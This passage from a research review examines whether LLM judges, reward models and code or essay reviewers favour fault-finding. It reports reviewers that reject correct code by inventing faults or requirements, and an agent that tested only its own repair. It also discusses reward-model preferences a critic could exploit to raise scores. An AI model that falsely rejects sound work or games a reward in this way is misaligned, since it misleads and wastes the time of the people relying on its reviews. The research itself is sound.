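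Length may also have contributed, since o1's comments averaged 61 words, while those of seven of the nine assistants averaged under 40. A judge could reasonably give little credit to an acknowledgement as brief as "Super close!", which the researchers themselves scored only 1 out of 2.

The rubric in this study also made it hard for harshness to raise a score. A comment that called a correct part of the answer wrong was supposed to score 0 for identifying flaws, and a comment that ignored the student's successes lost marks for acknowledgement. A judge that only picks the better of two critiques has no such rules.

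Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, used a judge of that second kind, OpenAI's o4-mini. MAGIC is a system in which separate copies of a model each assess one trait of an essay, such as grammar, and another copy merges their comments. The study used 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, whose publisher had printed a commentary explaining each essay's score. The judge compared these human commentaries with feedback from several models, with and without MAGIC. The table shows how often it chose the model's feedback.

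| Source of feedback | Better on weaknesses | Better on strengths | More specific and actionable | More helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 58% | 67% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B with MAGIC | 80% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B with MAGIC | 77% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 25% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with MAGIC | 26% | 9% | 74% | 61% |

Across the table, helpfulness follows specific, actionable advice much more closely than fault-finding. The first two rows alone seem to support the hypothesis, since MAGIC made Gemma 3 12B better at highlighting weaknesses and worse at highlighting strengths, and the judge rated the result more helpful. But Llama with MAGIC lost badly on both weaknesses and strengths, and the judge still rated it more helpful than the human commentary 61% of the time. The human commentaries were at a disadvantage here because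 their purpose was to explain a score.

A general preference for model-written text could explain Gemma's success, but length can't explain all of it, since Gemma's feedback without MAGIC averaged 181 words and the human commentaries 198. Jordan and colleagues had people judge 12 of the pairs, and the kappa between o4-mini and the human verdicts was zero on both actionability and overall helpfulness. However, a judge that chooses the model every time will have a kappa of zero regardless of the human verdicts. Jordan and colleagues' impression was that the human commentaries were better at highlighting weaknesses, which contradicts o4-mini's verdict on Gemma.

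Results from one judge may not hold for another. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had several LLM judges compare model-written and human critiques of images. Over the same 600 pairs, Claude Opus 5 preferred the model's critique 51% of the time and GPT-4o 89%. The judges largely agreed on what the critiques were like but differed in which they preferred. GPT-4.1 seems to favour detail, since *MM-CRITIC* (2025) reports that it tended to give longer, more elaborate critiques higher scores. A critic could score higher with such a judge by pointing out more faults, but also by adding praise or explanation.

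### Naming the fault or proposing a repair

If judges reward fault-finding for its own sake, they should favour a critic that has learned to name the worst fault. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a critic while studying three possible rewards. People had rated 1,920 pieces of feedback on short stories, and the researchers trained one small reward model to predict each of these ratings:

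- priority, or whether the feedback identifies the story's biggest problem
- specificity, or whether it is valid and particular to the story
- actionability, or whether following it would improve the story

They then trained versions of a Gemma model on different combinations of the three rewards. Three LLM judges compared the results in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders, and the researchers converted the verdicts into average ranks.

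| Version of the critic | Short stories, most with planted flaws | Moral tales | Stories from a writing forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Reward for priority only | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Reward for actionability only | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Of the eight versions of the model, the one trained only to name the biggest problem ranked last on two of the three sets, below the version with no extra training. On the first set, the priority reward rose from 0.67 to 0.97 while the judges' opinion of the feedback declined. This is over-optimisation of a reward for fault-finding, but the judges did not favour what was being rewarded.

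Five human evaluators agreed with the judges about which version was best. They gave the actionability version 4.0 out of 5 for constructiveness, compared with 3.6 for the untrained model. Their constructiveness ratings also tracked actionability more closely than they tracked priority.

Self-preference can't explain the ranking of these versions, since they all came from the same Gemma model. The level of detail might, because a suggested fix adds information that a complaint alone lacks. The judges were also told to choose the more "constructive" feedback, which may have steered them towards suggestions. Asking them to choose the more perceptive feedback would have been a fairer test of whether they mistake fault-finding for insight.

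The study provides little evidence about false criticism or about praise. None of the three rewards separately checked accuracy, so a critic could earn a high reward by suggesting a useful-sounding fix for a problem the story didn't have. Stahl and colleagues also left out a fourth human rating, of whether the feedback gave positive comments appropriately, because it applied to only one of their sets of stories.

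### How researchers find hidden preferences

A reward model gives a score without a reason, so researchers must infer what it favours. The simplest method is to sort pairs of answers by some feature and see whether the reward model makes more mistakes when the worse answer has more of it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this for length in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The reward model FsfairX chose the better answer 95% of the time when it was the longer one, but 78% when it was the shorter one. Another, GRM, was right about 90% of the time in both cases. Researchers could sort pairs of critiques the same way, by whether the more accurate one is also the harsher. Shinoda and colleagues examined five features, including bold text and exclamation marks, but not tone or criticism.

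Sorting shows only that a feature goes along with higher scores. Harsh critiques may also be longer, for example, so the reward model may be responding to length. Counterfactual rewriting avoids this problem by changing the feature itself. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a language model looks at two answers and proposes a feature that might explain why one scored higher. An editing model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the explanation passes if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

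Plausible explanations often fail this test. When GPT-4o proposed the features for FsfairX, only 36% passed in both directions, and He and colleagues' best trained explainer reached 48%. A conclusion, drawn from reading a reward model's choices, that it favoured a review for its harshness needs the same test.

In one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the method found a preference for friendly, validating language, which runs against the hypothesis. It also identified six features that could raise scores without improving the answer. One was more assertive wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Others were padding and material beyond the request. A critique that states doubtful faults firmly and adds peripheral ones would have all three. Contempt and fault-finding were not among the six, but He and colleagues based the list on only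 50 pairs of answers and trained the explainer mostly on general preference data, where critiques may be rare.

Rewriting has its own weakness because the editing model leaves traces of its style, which is probably the problem with Li and colleagues' edited reviews. Reber and others proposed a remedy in 2024, described by He and colleagues, in which the text is rewritten twice. To measure the effect of contempt, an editing model would make a mild review contemptuous, then make that version mild again. Researchers would compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites carry the editing model's style, so its effect on the comparison largely cancels out.

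Attribute weighting needs no rewriting and works well for LLM judges, which can answer questions about what they read. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked an overall winner and also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity. For each judge, the researchers then fitted the formula

```
P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^-(b + w1 × d1 + w2 × d2 + ... + w87 × d87))
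```

Each d records which answer the judge rated as having more of an attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight in the judge's choices. The constant b accounts for any remaining preference for one side.

Suppose a judge gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and the number of faults a weight of 0.6 (both numbers are invented). Critique A is more accurate and critique B lists more faults, so d is 1 for accuracy and −1 for the number of faults. The judge picks A 71% of the time. If it can't tell which critique is more accurate, d for accuracy is 0 and it picks B 65% of the time. A judge that gives much more weight to accuracy can therefore still favour the longer list of faults when it can't check them.

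Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this worry is realistic. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed about individual attributes 86% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time about factual accuracy. Judges also weighted the attributes differently. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, so a judge like it might well penalise contempt.

The weights are correlations, so a judge that appears to value fault-finding may be responding to something that usually accompanies it. Attribute weighting is therefore better for identifying attributes that may influence a judge, while rewriting is better for testing whether they do.

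### The missing experiment

A direct test could reuse the binary search. Changing the loop's condition from `low <= high` to `low < high` would make the false complaint about the last remaining entry true. The critique would stay the same word for word, so its style could not affect the comparison.

Every version of the critique would begin with the same mild comment about the overflow and end with a different sentence of about the same length.

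| Final sentence | With `low <= high` | With `low < high` |
|---|---|---|
| "The loop stops before it checks the last remaining entry." | False fault | True fault |
| "The loop correctly checks the last remaining entry as well." | Deserved compliment | Undeserved compliment |
| "The function returns a position, or −1 if nothing matches." | Neutral | Neutral |

The neutral sentence controls for length, and the compliment controls for detail because, like the complaint, it makes a specific claim about the same line of code.

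To test tone, the researchers would write a mild and a harsh version of the overflow comment, with the same claims and about the same number of words. People who don't know the purpose of the study should check that the claims match. If a model does the rewriting, it should rewrite both versions and come from a different model family than the judge.

A further set could vary the number of faults. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes real peer reviews with 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 matching questions, many of them routine requests such as to report standard deviations or test more languages. Scoring critiques with one, five and forty such points would show whether a reward model's score ever stops rising as points are added. Length would increase with the number of points, so each list needs a counterpart of equal length that explains one important fault in detail.

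An LLM judge should see each pair of critiques in both orders, and if its verdicts differ, each critique gets half a win. A reward model that scores one critique at a time doesn't need this. The judge's instructions must also stay the same throughout. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), the politeness of the prompt appeared to change how strictly judges scored search results more than how well they told good results from bad. Politeness affected absolute scores much more than rankings, which is a reason to compare critiques directly.

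The number of pairs depends on the smallest preference worth detecting. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 pairs, given an 80% chance of success and a two-sided test at the 5% level:

```
n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 - 0.5)²
  = (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025
  ≈ 780
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The pairs must be independent, so the study needs 780 different pieces of work, and a pair shown in both orders counts only once. A study that makes five comparisons and divides the 5% level among them would need about 1,170 pairs for each comparison. At Lambert's estimate of under a cent for a model's preference, judging 780 pairs in both orders would cost less than $16, though preparing the critiques would cost far more.

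The results would separate explanations that existing studies leave tangled together.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The harsh version beats the mild one with the same claims | The model rewards harshness itself |
| The complaint beats the compliment, whichever is true | The model rewards fault-finding regardless of accuracy |
| The compliment beats the complaint, whichever is true | The model rewards praise regardless of accuracy |
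| Whichever of the two is true wins | The model rewards accuracy |
| Both beat the neutral sentence but tie with each other, whichever is true | The model rewards specific detail and can't check it |

Real results would probably be mixed. For example, a judge might pick the complaint over the compliment 90% of the time when the complaint is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If true and false complaints were equally common, the judge would be right 80% of the time but would pick the complaint 60% of the time, so it would lean towards fault-finding. That lean may be sensible if missing a bug does more harm than a false alarm. The same reasoning would not justify preferring the harsh version of the overflow comment, because both versions give the programmer the same warning.

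A tie would also be informative, because it would rule out even the modest 55% preference. If harsh comments won exactly half of 780 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from 46.5% to 53.5%. Because judges differ so much, this result would apply only to the models tested.

Having people judge the same pairs would show where any preference comes from. If people and the reward model both favoured the harsh version, the reward model probably learned the preference from its raters. If only the reward model favoured it, the cause would be something else, such as training pairs in which the harsh critiques happened to be the accurate ones.

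Researchers could then test the fourth premise by running a version of Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N experiment with the same reward model and reviews that a critic wrote under a neutral prompt.

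## Code review: how often models reject correct code

False criticism is easier to detect in code than in most other work, because running a program often shows whether a reported fault is real. Researchers can therefore give a model correct programs and count how many it rejects.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 pairs of short Python programs from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each pair came with a written description of a task and contained one program that was supposed to solve it and one with a bug. The models received one program at a time and judged, without running it, whether it met the description. The paper calls a false rejection, in which a model rejects a correct program, a "false negative".

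The researchers used three prompts to ask whether a program met its description. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The third asked for an explanation and a repaired program only if the answer was no. The table shows how many of the correct HumanEval programs each model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
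|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs with the first prompt and 120 with the third. It also caught more bugs, but it could improve only slightly because it had approved just 2.4% of the buggy programs with the first prompt. Claude and Gemini rejected correct programs at almost the same rate as GPT-4o with the first prompt, but their rates changed much less.

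Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that would make it fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it reported a mistake at a boundary, and in 11.7% it misread the description. The false complaint about the binary search's loop would be a boundary error. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly reporting faults that didn't exist rather than nitpicking. Jin and Chen did not measure tone.

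### What these rates mean for a team

Suppose programmers submit 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and GPT-4o makes mistakes as often as it did on HumanEval.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes it flags | 98 | 100 |
| Correct changes it flags | 236 | 659 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 13% |

The longer prompt catches 2.4 more bugs on average and raises 423 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 5 minutes to check and wastes another 10, as in the earlier invented example, the extra alarms take up about 106 hours. The longer prompt is then worth using only if missing each extra bug would have wasted more than about 43 hours.

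The share of flags that are right also depends on how many changes are faulty. Half of the programs in the study had bugs, and if half of a team's changes did too, 58% of GPT-4o's flags with the longer prompt would be right. A reviewer that seems reasonable in such a test can therefore still be wrong about most of the code it flags for a team whose code is usually sound.

### Testing the proposed repair

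The third prompt gave Jin and Chen a way to check rejections, because it produced a repaired program that they could run. Their filter runs the original program and the repair on the collection's tests, and on further tests that GPT-4o generates from the description. It then follows four rules:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the repair was unnecessary and the filter approves the original.
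- If the original passes and the repair fails, the repair introduced a bug and the filter approves the original.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the generated tests may be too demanding, so the filter uses only the collection's tests and lets the model reconsider up to twice. If this doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

The filter reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval fell from 70.7% in this part of the study to 23.2%, while the share of buggy programs it approved rose from zero to 1.8%. In the example of the team with 1,000 changes, GPT-4o with the filter would flag 98 changes correctly and 209 wrongly, slightly fewer false alarms than when it gives only a verdict.

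But the filter would discard the true complaint about the binary search. Replacing `(low + high) / 2` with the safe formula doesn't change the result on an array small enough for an ordinary test, so the filter would treat the repair as unnecessary. The filter works best when a test could reveal the alleged fault, and it can fail to distinguish a subtle real bug from an imaginary one.

### "Correct" programs with real bugs

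Some of the rejections that Jin and Chen counted as false were justified. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated their study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the programs more thoroughly.

The released MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed them, including 252 of the buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different tasks, so a model that rejected one correct program could have the same mistake counted about six times.

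The table shows how much the models and the checking each changed the average rate of false rejection.

| Models and programs | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original programs | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original programs | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, after an audit with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after further checks for hidden bugs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

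The newer models rejected correct code about a third as often as the original five did on the same programs. The obvious explanation is that the newer models are better, but some settings also differed between the studies. The longer prompt still multiplied false rejections by about 1.4 in both studies.

The audit kept programs that passed the strongest available tests, and added Java translations of the HumanEval programs. Farrag later found that 79 of the supposedly correct programs in the audited set failed on valid inputs. Removing those programs caused most of the drop in the last row. The figures in that row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for bugs mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

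Many of the hidden bugs resembled the one in the binary search. One round of checks found 39 more faulty programs, 28 of them in Java, where common problems included integer overflow. Twenty-two of the 39 failed only at a numeric limit. If a team doesn't care about such limits and counts all programs with only this kind of bug as correct, the rate with the longer prompt rises from 5.9% to 8.7%. For 29 of the 39 programs, at least one model that rejected the program had named the actual bug.

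The task descriptions could be wrong too. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5, so a model could reasonably reject a program for following this example.

At the newer models' lowest false-rejection rates, a team reviewing 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, would see 99 correct flags and 33 false ones with the short prompt, or 99 correct and 53 false with the long one. In return for the 20 extra false alarms, the long prompt would also give the team explanations and proposed repairs. When the newer models correctly rejected a buggy program, their repairs passed the tests 93% of the time, and LLM judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. When the models wrongly rejected a program that had passed all the checks, 29%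 of the repairs broke it or failed to run, though that figure comes from only 121 repairs.

Farrag also reran the filter on the audited Python programs. It overturned only 62 of 195 apparently false rejections, mostly because the model's repair often behaved differently from the original program. Farrag examined 64 cases in which the two gave different outputs on an input that the description allowed. The description supported the repair in 57 of them and the original program in two, so the filter was often right to keep the rejection.

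A reviewer that can run code may still not test its complaints. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed the audited HumanEval programs. It approved none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of the supposedly correct ones. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own repair, not the program it was reviewing.

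### Errors in hardware review

Models also reject too much correct hardware code, at least when they are older or weaker. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Simulation confirmed which design in each pair was correct. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times.

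False rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.4 at 28.9%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so a model could have a low false rejection rate without missing many more bugs. False rejections often occurred because models misunderstood Verilog or invented requirements, such as a particular way of resetting the circuit that wasn't in the description.

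A reviewer that rejects almost everything will also reject most buggy designs, so counting correct verdicts alone can overstate its ability to find bugs. Mahmud therefore had LLM judges compare the models' complaints with the actual bugs, and a person checked every complaint that the judges marked false. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Across all models, 94% of the correct rejections cited the real bug.

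### Whether preference training causes the false rejections

GPT-4o rejected correct code more often when asked to explain its verdict. This is what we would expect if models reject correct code to seem insightful, since a bare "no" gives them little chance to impress anyone. GPT-4o's complaints about logic were vague, but they could impress a reader who didn't check them.

However, the prompt may explain part of the increase. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for extra work only if the answer is no, which could suggest a rejection is expected. This can't explain GPT-4o's jump with the second prompt, which asked for an explanation either way. But Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs with that prompt, so asking for an explanation doesn't always increase fault-finding.

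Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a model could reject the code and then have to defend that verdict. In 61 of GPT-4o's answers, the explanation contradicted the verdict, and in 93% of those, GPT-4o rejected the program but gave an explanation that supported accepting it. A model trying to show insight would more likely have claimed to find a fault, though these contradictions made up a small share of GPT-4o's answers.

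Mahmud tested three models that initially gave short answers. Having them give the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by eight points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit's logic did not help if they still gave the verdict first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

This result is evidence against a trained habit of finding fault for show, since a model with that habit should have found at least as many faults when it could discuss the design first. Hasty guessing fits the result better. It doesn't explain why the models guessed in favour of rejection more often, but caution under uncertainty might. None of the prompts specified how serious each kind of mistake would be.

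Models sometimes lean towards approval instead. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 2,686 functions, some written by people and some by models. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and approved 50% of the faulty ones. In Python, it rejected 54% of the correct functions and approved 35% of the faulty ones. A general preference for fault-finding would not obviously make the same model too lenient in Java and too strict in Python.

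GPT-4-turbo rejected correct code more often when people had written it than when models had. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code may seem less natural to a model. Task difficulty might also explain the gap, since models probably wrote correct functions mainly for the easier tasks.

The researchers also took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved and made two new versions of each, one with a bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. In Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy versions and 36% of the harmless ones. It was clearly responding to the bugs, but it also rejected many functions that did the same thing as ones it had approved. When the researchers examined a sample of false rejections from all eight models, the most common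 cause was hallucination, such as criticism of statements that weren't in the function.

More capable models may reject correct code less often. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of Farrag's audited programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of those programs had hidden bugs, so Opus's rate could be lower partly because it missed them. The two models may also have had different preference training.

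None of these studies compared the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether that training made false rejections more common. Researchers could test this by measuring the probability that each version gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the same programs are correct, which would work even if the earlier version can't write a good review.

### How programmers respond to automated comments

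Tests on short functions leave out most of what a working reviewer needs to know, such as how a change affects the rest of the code. Records from real projects include that context, but few show whether a review comment was correct. Most show only how programmers responded to it, and studies differ on what counts as a successful comment.

Trębacz and colleagues report how often programmers changed their code after a comment from OpenAI's reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counts comment threads that project members marked as resolved.

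*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a result from the manufacturer Beko, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one from Google. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares four automated tools on GitHub with human reviewers.

| Reviewer | What counted as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | The author changed the code | 53% |
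| CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A project member marked the thread as resolved | 71% |
| Beko's tool | The comment was resolved | 74% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | The comment was resolved | About 40% |
| Four tools on GitHub | A code change addressed a valid comment | 1% to 19% |
| People, in the same study as those four tools | A code change addressed a valid comment | 60% |

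We can't use these rates to rank the tools. A programmer can mark a thread as resolved after fixing the bug or simply to dismiss the comment. They might also change correct code to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore an accurate comment because the problem is trivial.

Lin and colleagues provide the most detail about why developers reject comments. They analysed 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply, using GPT-5.1 to classify most of the replies. Developers rejected 56% of the comments. In 43% of those rejections, the developer said the reported fault wasn't real, so by the developers' account, about a quarter of all the comments with replies were false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit labelled a warning about an endless loop "Critical", but the developer explained that the server prevented the loop.

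Another 42% of the rejected comments were valid but didn't suit the developer's intentions or preferences. For example, CodeRabbit recommended error handling for a function in a prototype that the developer had deliberately kept simple. Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices were the main reasons developers gave for leaving comments unresolved.

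More than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments received no reply, so the share that developers called false, a quarter, may not hold for all its comments. Developers may reply mostly when they disagree and fix the other problems without replying, or they may ignore the worst comments. Among comments with replies, the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

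Companies that deploy reviewers have a strong reason to limit false alarms, since programmers can ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's reviewer to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. It commented on only 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Programmers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of the reactions users left on its comments were positive.

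Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's first attempt, which gave a model the changed lines and a simple prompt. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare then divided the work among up to seven specialised reviewers, told them what not to report, and had another model remove doubtful findings and nitpicks. It also set the system to approve a change if the only finding was one minor warning.

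The new system averaged about 1.2 findings per review over 131,246 reviews. Engineers overrode it on 0.6% of the changes submitted. Most findings did not block a change and needed no override, so this rate doesn't mean that 99.4% of the findings were right.

Because of such choices, a low rate of false alarms in a finished product is weak evidence of what general preference training teaches a model. Cloudflare's first attempt was closer to a model with only general training, and it did flag too many faults. But Cloudflare did not report how often those complaints were false, and the model saw little beyond the changed lines. In OpenAI's tests, that kind of limited context led to false alarms.

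## Essay grading: how severely models score

Nobody can run an essay to see whether it works, so researchers usually compare a model's marks with marks from people.

### Severity and agreement

Educational measurement separates a rater's severity from how well the rater agrees with others about which essays are better. Suppose a teacher and three models each score the same three essays out of 1,000 points.

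| | Teacher | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 480 | 520 | 320 | 640 |
| Essay 2 | 640 | 680 | 480 | 480 |
| Essay 3 | 800 | 840 | 640 | 800 |
| Average difference from teacher | | +40 | −160 | 0 |
| Correlation with teacher | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Models A and B rank the essays as the teacher does, so both correlate perfectly with the teacher, but their marks differ from the teacher's and from each other's on every essay. If the pass mark is 600, essay 2 passes with Model A and fails with Model B. Model C is neither severe nor lenient on average, but it puts essay 1 above essay 2.

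Researchers often estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the odds that a rater awards one score rather than the score just below it:

```
log( P(higher score) / P(lower score) )
  = quality of the work - severity of the rater
    - difficulty of the criterion - threshold between the two scores
```

Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give either of the two scores. A rater with a severity of 2.34, the highest in the audit described next, would give the higher score 9% of the time.

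### An audit of 12 models

The most thorough measurement of severity is in *LLM Judges as Raters* by Sunkavalli (2026), who registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. The study used 2,377 essays, and each model marked each one three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills, in steps of 40. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had each marked. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only 11 models marked the English essays.

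The table shows how far each model's marks were from the human marks on average. A negative number means the model marked lower.

| Model | Portuguese essays, points out of 1,000 | Correlation with human marks, Portuguese | English essays, % of the score range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
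| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 models gave lower marks than human graders did. The most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart, more than one 40-point step on each of the five skills. Their correlations with the human marks were nearly the same, so someone choosing a grader by correlation alone would have missed this difference in severity.

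All 11 models scored the English essays lower than the trained raters did, by 12% to 31% of the score range on average. The two raters differed from each other by at most 1%. But trained raters have practised applying a shared standard, while the models had only a written scoring guide.

A model's severity also depended on the task. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese scoring guide, the models' order from lenient to severe barely changed, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models' severity by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. Severity measured with one scoring guide may therefore not apply to another.

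The models returned scores without written feedback, so the audit can't show whether they marked low because they found more faults, whether those faults were real, or how harshly the models would have described them. The 100-token limit on answers also left no room to reason before marking, and hasty verdicts were one cause of false rejections in the hardware reviews that Mahmud studied. All 12 models ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock.

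The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection doesn't identify the graders. If the graders were generous, the models may have been closer to the official standard than they appear in the table. But the 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on the human marks. The English results also have a better reference.

### What calibration can and can't correct

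Sunkavalli tested a correction that adds the same number of points to each of a model's marks. The number was the average difference between the human marks and the model's on anchor essays, which people had already scored.

The models' typical error (the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors) was 191 points without correction. Correcting for average severity reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. A linear correction, which can also stretch or shrink the scale, reduced it to 154, but this improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Average severity accounted for only about a sixth of the typical error. The rest was disagreement about particular essays, some of it probably due to mistakes in the human marks.

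The correction matters most near a pass mark. Judged by the human marks, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays when the pass mark was 600. Correcting its marks with 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Averaging several marks from the same model for each essay doesn't solve this, because it makes the marks more consistent but no closer to the human ones.

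A single correction also fails if a model is lenient with weak essays and severe with strong ones. On the Portuguese essays, the models marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact called regression to the mean. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person marked them too low, so almost any second marker would give them more. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's marks and compared the models' marks with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

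*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave marks 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100 lower than human markers did, depending on the model and the university. But they marked work that people had scored below 50 about 12 points higher than people did, and first-class work (70 or above) about 12 points lower.

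Regression to the mean inflates these 12-point gaps too, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because the models' marks were much less spread out than the human marks. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching its marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6, because this also magnified its mistakes about particular assignments.

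The models' generosity towards weak essays is hard to reconcile with a general habit of finding fault, because a critic who wants to look clever would find plenty to attack in a failing essay. The small average shortfall is weaker evidence against such a habit. Corsi and colleagues chose the prompts that gave the most accurate marks, and all of these told the models how often each grade usually occurred. The models might be more severe without that information. When they were also told not to bunch marks in the middle, two of the three models marked even lower.

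### Whether newer versions are more severe

Sunkavalli's audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. A positive number in the table means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Portuguese essays, points out of 1,000 | English essays, percentage points of the score range |
|---|---|---|
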